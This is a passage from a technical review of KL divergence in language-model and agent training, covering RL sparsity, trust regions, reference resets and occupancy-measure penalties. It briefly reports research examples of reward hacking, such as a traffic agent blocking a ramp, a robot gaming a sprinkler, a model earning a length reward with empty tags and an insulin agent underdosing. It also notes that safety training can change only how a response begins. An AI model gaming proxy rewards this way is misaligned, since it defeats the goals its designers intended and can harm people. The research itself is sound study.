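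On the 2024 problems, the divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. DAPO has no KL penalty, so changes can be this sparse without one. The team found similar patterns in models with 7, 8 and 24 billion parameters, and on a set of graduate-level science questions.

The team's figures are Jensen–Shannon divergences, so adding them up doesn't give a total KL. They also depend only weakly on how rare a token was under the base policy. In the earlier yes/no example, the shift from 90/10 to 50/50 has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.10 nats. If the base had given "no" a probability of one in a million, that divergence would roughly double to 0.22 nats, while the KL would rise twelvefold.

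The main measurements also exclude unlikely tokens. The team generated answers with a common setting that keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 70%, and compared the distributions after the same cut. Suppose the base gives one token a probability of 99% and the trained model gives it 75%, with a single alternative making up the rest. After the cut, both models give the first token a probability of 100%, so the measured divergence is zero, but the KL between the full distributions is 0.60 nats. The team repeated the comparison with estimates of the full distributions and still found sparse changes, so the cut doesn't explain the main result.

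On average, the divergence was highest near the start of an answer, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. The team links the early peak to choices about how to approach the problem, and the late rise to formatting the answer and deciding when to stop. Individual answers varied a lot, with sharp divergences scattered throughout.

The type of token is a poor predictor of where the models differ. Numerals and operators mostly had low divergence, while connecting words and words about reasoning often had high divergence. But "the", one of the most frequent words at high-divergence positions, had almost no divergence most times it appeared.

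Even where the models differed most, training mainly reordered tokens that were already plausible under the base model. At positions with a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.1, the trained model's most likely token was among the base's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's most likely tokens at these positions had a base probability below 1%, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. A token with a base probability of at least 1% can't have a log ratio above 4.6 nats, so large totals in these models would have to come mostly from many moderate changes.

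Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given texts, changed far more positions. When the same base model was fine-tuned on 42,000 examples from a dataset of DeepSeek-R1's answers, the divergence was again highest near the start, but it stayed elevated throughout the answer. Changes at more positions would be expected, because this model had to learn another model's way of writing, whereas reinforcement learning starts from the model's own answers.

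### Swapping tokens between the models

To find out whether the few divergent positions cause the improvement, the Qwen Pilot Team switched between the two models during generation. In one experiment, the base model wrote the answer, but the trained model chose any token where the divergence exceeded a threshold. A second experiment swapped these roles. The thresholds ranged from 0.03 to 0.1, depending on the model and test, and answers were limited to 8,000 tokens.

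| Test and trained model | Main writer | Tokens changed per answer | Share of answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Base | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | Trained | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Base | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | Trained | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |
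| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Base | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | Over 14% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | Trained | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | Under 4% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Base | 230 | 6.5% | 5% | Over 33% |
| AIME 2025, DAPO | Trained | 181 | 9.9% | 32% | Under 4.5% |

(The counts leave out swaps in which the token stayed the same.)

Replacing 1.5% to 8% of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices was enough to match the trained model's accuracy, and replacing 5% to 10% of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices was enough to erase the gain. In both cases, accuracy changed gradually as more swaps were allowed, so no single decision accounts for the difference. Accuracy improved much more slowly when tokens were swapped at random positions.

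The replacement tokens mostly looked reasonable, and a human reader would often have considered them interchangeable with the originals. They still led to different answers, because the model conditions each token on all the earlier ones.

The trained model contributes more than 38 tokens' worth of information, because the procedure runs it at every position to decide whether to swap, and uses its token wherever the two models clearly differ. The mixture should therefore behave much like the trained model, and the team derives a bound on how much the two can differ.

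The derivation uses the chain rule. At a swapped position, the mixture uses the distribution of the model that supplies the replacement tokens, so the divergence from that model is zero. At any other position it uses the main writer's distribution, and if the threshold is a KL of ε, the divergence there is at most ε. Adding these up along texts written by the mixture gives

KL(mixture ‖ supplier) ≤ ε · E[N₀]

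where N₀ is the number of positions without a swap. This bound says nothing about the distance between the base and the trained model, because the positions where they differ most are the ones it leaves out.

It can also be very loose. In the first row of the table, answers had roughly 1,000 tokens, and the trained model chose about 75 of them, of which 38 changed. With a KL threshold of 0.03, the bound would be about 27 nats, enough to permit almost any change in behaviour. The team notes that the average divergence at unswapped positions is typically far below ε. (The experiments used Jensen–Shannon thresholds, for which the corresponding result needs a weighted version of that divergence, with weights that depend on how likely each model is to reach the history.)

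Sparse changes can still add up to a large total. If the models diverged by 0.5 nats at each of those 75 positions and nowhere else, the total would be about 38 nats. The DAPO-trained model chose about 410 tokens per answer on the same test, which would make 205 nats at 0.5 nats each. Both totals would be far above the 13.8 nats needed to make a one-in-a-million event certain, even though both trained models would match the base at most positions.

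### Published totals

Few papers report the KL of whole texts. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) tuned a small model, a version of GPT-2, to write positive movie reviews. Its KL from the model it started as, summed over each text and averaged over 512 prompts, was 6.76, presumably in nats, since natural logarithms are the convention.

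These figures depend on how the divergence is measured. With one sample per prompt, the plain log ratio gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16. Summing the exact divergence at every step of the sampled text reduced the standard deviation to 0.11. The k3 estimator, applied to whole texts, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Amini and colleagues attribute its instability to rare samples, often negative reviews, that were more probable under the original model.

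In Gao and colleagues' experiments without a KL penalty, the total KL divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. True quality peaked at almost the same total for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger totals. It compares three reasoning models with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size, and compares that chat model with its own pretrained base. Each figure is a log ratio summed over the tokens of a response and averaged across responses, again presumably in nats.

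| Prompts | Chat model from pretrained base | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent news questions | 13.4 | 8.5 | 294 | 12.3 |
| Moral judgments | 8.6 | 19.3 | 410 | 26.6 |
| Continuing toxic text | 23.4 | 346 | 474 | 357 |

DeepScaleR, the model trained by reinforcement learning, is 8.5 nats from the chat model on news questions and 346 on toxic text, so no single total describes it. It started from the distilled model in the last column, so its totals combine the effects of distillation and reinforcement learning.

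Kini and colleagues attribute much of the divergence to the reasoning that these models write before they answer. By the chain rule, the total is the divergence of the reasoning plus the expected divergence of the answer given that reasoning. A model could therefore have a large total even if it answered exactly as the chat model would after the same reasoning. Reasoning also makes responses longer, so a large total can be a small divergence per token. If responses to the toxic prompts averaged 2,000 tokens, 346 nats would be about 0.17 nats per token.

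The models with the largest totals tended to lose the most on tests of safety and reliability. On moral questions, supervised fine-tuning reduced accuracy from 59% to 26% and raised the refusal rate from under 1% to 83%. But the total poorly predicts any particular change. Reinforcement learning and distillation had similar totals on toxic prompts, but reinforcement learning raised the average toxicity score from 18% to 31%, while distillation raised it only to 20%. This comparison is rough because the toxicity scores are averages over models of several sizes and the totals come only from the smallest ones.

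Some published KL figures can't be converted into totals. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the token-level divergence from the pretrained model first fell and then rose sharply as they fine-tuned on more data. They computed it over only the ten tokens that the fine-tuned model scored highest, after rescaling both models' probabilities for those tokens. This is enough to show a trend, but it leaves out the rest of the vocabulary.

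### Safety training and the first few tokens

Training a model to refuse harmful requests can change its predictions at even fewer positions. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their pretrained bases. They took 330 harmful instructions, paired each with a harmful answer from another model, and measured the KL at every token of those answers. The KL was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

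These per-token figures don't add up to the total divergence, because the histories don't come from the chat models, which would almost never write such answers. Llama's chat model began 96% of its responses to the instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The measurements show that, once a harmful answer has begun, the chat model continues it much as the pretrained model would.

The pretrained models could already continue a refusal once it was started. Without a supplied opening, the base Llama model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions and the base Gemma model to 85.4%. When Qi and colleagues began the responses with a few words of refusal, these rates fell to between 1% and 16%, depending on the wording. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by changing only how a response begins.

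Such a change needs little KL. Llama's base model responded safely 31.4% of the time. If that rate were the same for every instruction, making a safe response certain would take at least log(1/0.314), or about 1.2 nats. For Gemma, the minimum would be 1.9 nats. Training reaches this minimum only if it leaves the base model's distribution over safe responses unchanged, so a KL penalty does not encourage changes to how a refusal continues.

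*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation for why most of the learning happens at the opening of a refusal. A pretrained model tends to continue a text in the way it began, so it already predicts the later words of a refusal well, and the training signal at those words is weak. Ordinary chat training may also make mostly superficial changes. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) describes earlier work in which nearly all the divergence between pretrained and chat models fell on discourse markers, polite phrases and safety disclaimers.

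Later safety methods show that this concentration isn't inevitable. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before it decides whether to refuse. The safety-trained model diverged from an otherwise similar model without that training throughout the assessment, with the divergence peaking near the decision and then fading. Both models differed sharply from the pretrained base starting at the first token, because the base answers immediately. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports high KL throughout responses to safety prompts and low KL on general prompts.

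A summed KL penalty is larger for safety training that changes the whole response than for training that changes only the opening, and the difference grows as responses get longer.

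## Limits on each training update, and resetting or dropping the reference model

All the totals so far measure distance from a fixed base policy. Most training programs also limit the distance from the policy that generated the latest batch of training texts. This sampling policy is usually only a few updates old, so the limit keeps each update small, but the trained policy can still end up very far from the base. Many recipes for reasoning models use only this limit. Others keep a KL penalty but periodically replace the base, as its reference, with a recent copy of the trained policy.

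### Small updates, large distances

The usual way to limit an update is clipping, which PPO and GRPO both use. For each token in a training text, the program divides the token's probability under the current policy by its probability under the sampling policy. Once this ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further outside no longer improves the training objective.

Suppose that the base policy gives a certain reply one time in a million, and that each update multiplies the odds of that reply by 1.2, which keeps every probability ratio within the allowed range. After 76 updates, the policy gives the reply about half the time. No single update has a KL divergence above 0.005 nats, and all 76 add up to only 0.05 nats, but the final policy's KL divergence from the base is 6.4 nats.

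The chain rule adds up KL divergences over the steps of a text, but no such rule applies to successive training updates. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change. If a change is made in ten equal updates, each update's KL is about a hundredth of the KL for the whole change, so the ten add up to only about a tenth of it. Gao and colleagues found that total KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, as expected if the updates kept pushing in the same direction. The total variation distance after several updates is at most the sum of the distances for each update. With a limit of 0.05 per update, this bound reaches 1, the maximum possible distance, after 20 updates.

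### What goes wrong in a large update

Researchers call the set of policies that an update may reach a trust region. Updates need such a limit because the program estimates the new policy's reward from texts that another policy wrote. An exact correction would multiply each text's reward by the product of its token ratios, but over thousands of tokens this product varies wildly. Programs therefore optimize a substitute, or surrogate, which Li and colleagues write as the average over the sampling policy's texts of

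A · (ρ_1 + … + ρ_T)

where A is the text's reward minus a baseline and ρ_t is the ratio at token t. The sum captures the effect of changing each token's probability while the others stay as they were. It leaves out the effect of changing several at once.

For example, suppose that a 4,096-token answer earns a reward of 1 if it contains no mistakes, and that an update halves the rate of mistakes from one token in 1,000 to one in 2,000. The share of correct answers rises from 1.7% to 12.9%, but the surrogate predicts 5.1%, because it calculates the gain from each token's improvement as if all the other tokens still had the old mistake rate. The per-token KL of this update is only 0.0002 nats.

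The classical bound on this error multiplies two effects. Let ε be the largest total variation between the two policies at any history. With rewards between 0 and 1, the new policy's choice at step t changes the expected reward at a given history by at most 2ε. By then, the distribution of histories has itself shifted by at most (t − 1)ε. The error at step t is at most twice the product of these, and the sum over all steps is 2T(T − 1)ε². Pinsker's inequality, which limits total variation to √(KL/2), turns this into

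error ≤ T(T − 1)δ

where δ is the largest per-token KL. The bound grows with the square of the length because a change at any token can interact with a change at any earlier one.

At T = 100 and δ = 0.0001, the bound is 0.99. At T = 4,096 with the same δ, it is 1,677, which is too large to guarantee anything when the maximum reward is 1. For the update that halves the rate of mistakes, the bound is about 3,200, while the actual error is 0.08. A bound this loose doesn't show that training on long texts must fail.

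Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds, mainly by measuring the shift in histories more carefully. These are their values for the same length and per-token KL:

| How the bound measures the shift in histories | Growth with length | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up total variation token by token | T² | 1,677 |
| Adds up KL, then converts the sum to total variation | T^1.5 | 35.0 |
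| Uses the total KL of the whole text, 0.01 nats | T | 8.2 |
| Uses total variation, 0.005 per token and 0.05 for the whole text | T | 4.1 |

The second row applies the chain rule before Pinsker's inequality, so the shift grows with the square root of the number of tokens. The bounds in the last two rows grow in proportion to length only if the whole-text divergence stays fixed. Even the smallest value is four times the maximum reward. With the same KL figures, the third bound would fall below 1 only for texts shorter than 500 tokens.

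*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error is at most four times the maximum reward times the expected sum of the per-token total variations. This bound doesn't depend on the largest per-token divergence, although Li and colleagues state that every such bound does. If every token has a total variation of 0.005, the bound is 82 over 4,096 tokens, which is worse than most of those in the table. If the policies differ at only five tokens, by 0.04 each, it is 0.8 however long the text is.

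### Leaving out whole texts

The largest per-token divergence still matters in practice because one extreme token can spoil an update. Two policies with the same parameters can still differ sharply at a token. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, send each token through only a few subnetworks, and a small rounding difference between the generating and training software can change which subnetworks are used. In Li and colleagues' illustration, the same token then has a probability of 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. The KL at that token is about 5.9 nats, but it adds only 0.0014 nats to the average over a text of 4,096 tokens.

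Clipping doesn't always limit the effect of such a token. If its ratio is far above 1.2 and the text scored worse than average, the clipped objective still uses the full ratio, so a numerical glitch can produce a huge gradient. Trust Region Masking, a method from Li and colleagues, computes the exact KL between the two policies at every token of a text. If the KL exceeds a threshold at any token, the whole text contributes nothing to the update. Li and colleagues argue that removing only that token isn't enough, because doing so changes the gradient but leaves the two policies as far apart as before.

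The same is true of removing the whole text, as they acknowledge. Their guarantee requires the KL to stay below the threshold at every history the policies can reach. If it does, masking removes nothing. If it doesn't, the bound fails, however few texts the method removes. That leaves masking with two practical uses. It discards the noisiest gradients, and the share of texts it accepts indicates whether the requirement is plausible. (They recommend keeping that share above 70%.)

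The method also removes a larger share of long texts than of short ones. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, masking removes about 10% of texts with 1,000 tokens and 63% of those with 10,000. Li and colleagues propose variants that correct for length.

Masking was tested by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on math problems with GRPO. With ordinary clipping, the gap between the two policies was wider than with no clipping, and AIME 2025 scores were lower. Training was stable with either a threshold of 0.05 nats for the worst token or one of 0.001 nats for the average. Looser thresholds of 0.1 and 0.002 nats each failed alone but worked together, which suggests that extreme tokens and gradual drift are separate problems.

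These results support masking as a way to stabilize training, but they have little to do with the guarantee. A worst-token threshold of 0.05 nats is 500 times the 0.0001 used in the worked bounds, and at 4,096 tokens it gives a classical bound of about 840,000. Even if the per-token KL stayed under 0.05 nats at every history, the total over 4,096 tokens could reach about 205 nats in a single update.

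### Limiting the change at each token

Qi, Zhou and colleagues keep every text and change the rule for individual tokens. They object that clipping restricts rare tokens too much and common ones too little, because the probability ratio is a poor measure of how much a distribution has changed. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, far outside the usual clipping range, but moves only 1% of the probability and can add as little as 0.04 nats of KL divergence. Lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81, which is within the range, but moves 19% of the probability and adds at least 0.43 nats.

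The DPPO method blocks an update at a token only if the two policies' distributions already differ by more than a threshold and the update would push the token's probability further from its old value. To save memory, it estimates the divergence by treating the sampled token as one outcome and all other tokens as a second. This can underestimate the divergence but never overestimate it, and tracking the 20 most likely tokens as well made little difference to the results.

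An experiment on instability used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,460 math problems that the model could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Methods with no trust region collapsed, even at very low learning rates. DPPO came close to 100%, but it too collapsed when it measured divergence from the training software's recalculation of the old policy instead of from the probabilities that had generated the texts.

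Very few updates caused the instability. In an unstable method, the researchers blocked only updates that would lower the probability of a token in a wrong answer after that probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. These were at most 0.5% of all updates, and blocking them was enough to stabilize training. This weakens Li and colleagues' case for discarding whole texts. They are still right that token-level rules don't restore the guarantee, but training can evidently be stable without it. In five larger comparisons, most with a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, DPPO also learned faster than GRPO and scored higher.

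Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025), in *TROLL*, enforce a KL limit at each token more directly. When the new distribution p at a token is more than ε nats from the old distribution p_old, they replace it with the closest distribution that satisfies the limit. The solution is proportional to

p_old^(η/(1+η)) · p^(1/(1+η))

where η is just large enough to bring the divergence down to ε. Unlike clipping, this projection lets the model keep learning from tokens at the limit. It acts only during training, so a second term in the objective pulls the model's own output toward the projected distribution. Only 5 to 10 tokens usually account for 99.999% of the probability, which makes the calculation affordable.

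On held-out math problems, replacing clipping with this projection raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy from 64.0% to 69.1% with GRPO and from 60.2% to 71.5% with PPO. In 30 comparisons across two models, five training algorithms and three sets of problems, clipping did better only twice, both times by a small margin.

A limit at each token also lets the total divergence grow with length, and the limit starts afresh at every update. Becker and colleagues state that their method does not tie the model to a fixed reference. DPPO doesn't tie it to one either. Better trust regions make training more reliable and may allow it to run longer, which gives the policy more time to move away from the base.

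### Replacing the reference model

Some developers, including DeepSeek-R1's, keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current policy. Suppose that each round of training reaches its optimum. The first round multiplies the base probability of each output by exp(reward/β). The second starts from that result and multiplies by the same factor again. After K rounds, the policy is

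b(y) · exp(K · r(y)/β) / Z

with Z again making the probabilities sum to one. This is exactly the optimum for a single round with the coefficient β/K. Ten rounds at β = 0.1 therefore permit as much as one round at 0.01, and the limit of R_max/β on the total becomes K · R_max/β.

The divergences reported for each round can understate how far the policy has moved from the original base. If the reward is normally distributed under the base with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 1, each round raises the average reward by 1 and leaves the policy 0.5 nats from that round's reference. After ten rounds, the average reward has risen by 10 and the policy is 50 nats from the original base, but the divergences for the ten rounds add up to only 5 nats.

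The growth stops if the policy reaches a maximum reward. In the yes/no example with β = 0.455, the probability of "no" is 50% after one round, 90% after two and 98.8% after three, and the total divergence can never exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats. When the reward only marks an answer right or wrong, the optimum for a problem that the base solves once in 1,000 attempts is at most 6.9 nats from the base, however many rounds there are. But real training also makes changes that don't affect the reward, and the penalty no longer counteracts them once they are part of the new reference.

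In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 136,000 problems in math, code, science, logic and instruction following, with β = 0.0001. They report that if the reference model wasn't replaced, the KL term could come to dominate the loss as training went on, and the updates shrank. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that training of this kind typically stalls after a few hundred steps for this reason.

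This effect is surprising for such a small coefficient. The penalty is k3 in the loss, so its weight at a token is β · (b/p − 1). With β = 0.0001, this weight reaches 1, the size of a typical reward term, only if the token is about 10,000 times more likely under the reference than under the policy. Much of the problem probably comes from tokens that the policy has made very unlikely but still occasionally samples. Liu and colleagues also saw sudden spikes in measured KL, which would fit this explanation.

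They trained in eight successive runs. When scores fell or stopped improving, they replaced the reference model with a copy of the current policy and cleared the optimizer's state, the running averages it uses to scale updates. When they extended the first run without a reset, scores on programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, a second run with the same settings kept improving. By the end, the model's average score had risen by 14.7% in math and 13.9% in coding.

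The second run is the best evidence that a reset helps, but it doesn't show whether the new reference or the cleared optimizer was responsible. Later runs also added data, penalized answers that failed to end properly, and changed the number of samples per problem, so the final gains reflect the combined effect of the resets and these other changes.

### The dispute over the penalty in reasoning models

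*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the KL penalty. It argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so restricting this movement is unnecessary. This shows that a penalty could hold back learning, but not that it has no benefit. The recipe raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's AIME 2024 score to 50%, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO. The published breakdown attributes the improvement to five other changes, including a higher upper clipping limit and the removal of problems on which the sampled answers were all right or all wrong, and does not compare training with and without the penalty.

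*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained the same size of Qwen model with plain PPO and no KL term in either the reward or the loss. Training was stable, and the model outperformed DeepSeek's comparable one on math and science tests after a tenth as many training steps. The setup used each batch of 8,192 answers for only one policy update, so the answers always came from the current policy and a trust region mattered less. The experiment shows that training can be stable without a KL penalty, but the faster training may have had other causes, since the algorithm and the data also differed from DeepSeek's.

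The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a cleaner test. The Skywork team first trained a 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0.001, then ran a second stage twice from the same checkpoint, once with β = 0.001 and once with β = 0. The penalty held back improvement in the second stage, and the team left it out of their final recipe.

Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Without a KL penalty, their model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell sharply early in training. The model then kept producing similar answers, which gave it little to learn from. A penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001 reduced this problem. They suggest the penalty is unnecessary for a raw pretrained model but useful for one that can already reason. Their own starting model was of the second kind, distilled by DeepSeek from its larger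 R1 model.

The Skywork result doesn't fit that explanation, because the Skywork model was also a distilled version of R1. The results may differ because Skywork's coefficient was ten times larger and its recipe already rewarded entropy whenever it fell below a target. Liu and colleagues found that a similar mechanism, or *DAPO*'s higher clipping limit, also reduced the collapse. If the penalty helps mainly by preserving entropy, developers can preserve it in other ways that don't hold the model near a reference.

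Results from small models that process images or video also support keeping the penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL models to answer questions about distances, sizes and directions in videos. Training collapsed easily without the penalty (β = 0), but a coefficient of 0.0001 prevented this. They think the reason may be specific to this kind of task.

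The same experiments show that a reward based on fixed rules can still be a proxy that the model exploits, though a common reason for dropping the penalty is that such rewards are harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Liao and colleagues gave part of the reward for placing observations and answers inside the right tags, and some responses had correct tags but no observations. When the team added a reward for length, the model earned it by adding more empty tags. A tiny KL penalty evidently didn't prevent this.

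Most of these studies tested models on tasks like those in training, where a penalty meant to preserve other behaviour is least likely to show a benefit. *APO* (Hong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images on both visual math and general tasks. Without a penalty, the model learned faster on the math test and led for most of training, but its score then began to fall while the penalized model's kept rising. The penalized model did consistently better on the general tests. Hong and colleagues attribute the difference to forgetting, which would not have shown up in short runs tested only on math.

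They then made the penalty depend on difficulty. For correct answers, they multiplied β by 1 − exp(e · (d − 1)), where d is the share of the model's attempts at the problem that failed. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, the correct answer carries about 16% of the usual penalty, so the model can move away from the reference on problems the reference rarely solves. Together with a penalty on long wrong answers, this raised the visual math score from 57.8% to 66.2%. Scores on two general tests also rose, from 54.1% to 61.3% and from 47.6% to 48.9%.

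## Agents in environments: small changes of action, large changes of state

Each action an agent takes starts from the state its earlier actions produced, so a slight but consistent change in its actions can take it far from the states the base policy would reach. The total divergence over the episode limits how far the agent can drift, but the average divergence per step can be small even when the drift is large.

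### A small push, repeated

In a simple example, an agent moves along a line. At each step, the base policy draws a push from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The tuned policy's pushes have the same spread but a mean of 0.1. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. Each step therefore adds 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats.

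The agent's position is the sum of its pushes. The tuned policy's average position grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the spread of positions grows only with the square root of that number.

| Steps | KL per step (nats) | Total KL (nats) | Average shift | Standard deviation of position | Shift in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
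| 900 | 0.005 | 4.5 | 90 | 30 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 50 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

Any single push by one policy would be ordinary for the other, but after 900 steps the tuned policy is beyond position 90 in half of episodes and the base policy in about one in 740.

The position at any step depends only on the pushes so far, so by the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over position can't exceed the total KL accumulated by then. In this example the two quantities are equal, because a shift of 3 standard deviations also gives 3²/2 = 4.5 nats. A limit of 4.5 nats on the total would keep the average shift to at most 3 standard deviations over any number of steps, but a limit of 0.005 nats per step allows a shift of any size if the episode is long enough.

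The total KL is only an upper limit on the change of state, though. If the tuned policy alternated between average pushes of 0.1 and −0.1, its KL would also total 4.5 nats over 900 steps, but its final position would have the same distribution as the base policy's. The environment can also limit the effect of a steady push. If the agent loses 10% of its displacement at every step, the average shift levels off at 1, or 0.44 standard deviations, while the KL keeps growing.

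### Occupancy measures

To compare the states that two policies visit, researchers use the occupancy measure, the distribution of states, or of state-action pairs, that a policy visits over time. For an agent that doses insulin, the state occupancy measure is roughly the share of time that the patient's blood glucose spends at each level. Formally, the occupancy of state s and action a is

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · P(state s and action a at step t)

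where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2, … and the discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The factor 1 − γ makes the occupancies sum to one. If each reward depends only on the current state and action, a policy's average discounted reward is simply the average reward under its occupancy measure.

The chain rule also limits how far apart two occupancy measures can be. Each is a weighted average of the distributions at individual steps, and averaging can't raise the KL divergence above the average of the separate divergences. Working through the weights gives

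KL(μ_p ‖ μ_b) ≤ Σ γ^t · E[KL at step t].

The right-hand side is a discounted total, with no factor of 1 − γ to turn it into an average.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers should penalize divergence between occupancy measures instead of action distributions, because policies with similar actions can produce very different states. Their clearest example is a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health, but the proxy reward prioritizes reducing the cost of insulin. A policy trained on the proxy becomes more likely to give slightly less insulin, so its doses look much like the base policy's. But the effects on the patient accumulate, and typical glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

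### A guarantee from chi-squared

Laidlaw and colleagues start from the idea that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in familiar situations. They assume that the two rewards have a correlation r above zero across the state-action pairs that the base policy visits. Elsewhere, the rewards may disagree by any amount. If the tuned policy visits only pairs that the base policy sometimes visits, then

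true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures. Each gain is relative to the base policy, in units of that reward's standard deviation under the base.

The proof standardizes both rewards and subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the proxy's error, which has variance 1 − r² under the base policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that moving from one occupancy measure to another changes the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The error can therefore account for at most √((1 − r²) · χ²) of the proxy gain, and the rest must come from the true reward.

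With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 and a χ² of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. With the same proxy gain and a χ² of 4, the bound is −0.375, so the true reward may fall. χ² can become very large over long episodes. In the random walk, the χ² between the two policies' positions at step 900 is about 8,100, though the KL is only 4.5 nats.

The theorem provides a test for improvement, because a positive bound guarantees that the true reward has risen. It doesn't guarantee that any policy can pass the test. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive.

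### Why penalties on actions give no such guarantee

A second theorem in the paper shows that almost no penalty on action distributions can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For any f-divergence, and any increasing function applied to it, there is an environment where some policy beats the base policy on the penalized objective but earns less true reward.

The proof uses four states. An agent that starts in state 3 can move to state 4 but not back, and an agent that starts in any other state stays there. State 3 has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of −1, and in state 4 these are reversed. In states 1 and 2 the rewards agree, so the proxy is correlated with the true reward overall.

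With γ = 0.999, the base policy leaves state 3 with a probability of 0.1% per step, and the tuned policy with 0.2%. If r is 0.5, this raises the average proxy reward from 0 to 0.083 and lowers the average true reward from 0 to −0.083. The average action KL is only 0.000032 nats per step, so the penalty coefficient would have to exceed about 2,600 for the penalty to outweigh the gain in proxy reward. With γ = 0.9999 and leaving probabilities a tenth as large, that threshold rises to about 26,000. Like the opening move in the earlier example, an early departure increases the proxy reward for the rest of the episode, so a fixed penalty becomes less effective as the horizon grows.

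But the discounted total is 0.032 nats in both cases. The theorem applies to penalties that average the divergence over steps and weigh it against the average reward. This is equivalent to summing both, the arrangement under which the permitted total grows with length. It doesn't rule out a guarantee from a limit on the total itself. If the proxy's error is sub-Gaussian under the base policy with constant s, the square-root bound on rewards gives

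true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − s√(2D) )

where D is the discounted total KL. This needs no estimate of occupancy, but it can be very cautious, because D counts every change of action, including those that leave the state unaffected.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments where training on the proxy alone leads to reward hacking, which they define as earning less true reward than the base policy. In the traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true goal is short commutes. The hacking policy parks a car on the on-ramp so that highway traffic flows freely. In the pandemic simulator, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost. The other three environments are the insulin task, a chatbot trained against a small reward model and judged by a larger one, and a gridworld where a robot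 can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato appear watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
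| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State-action KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

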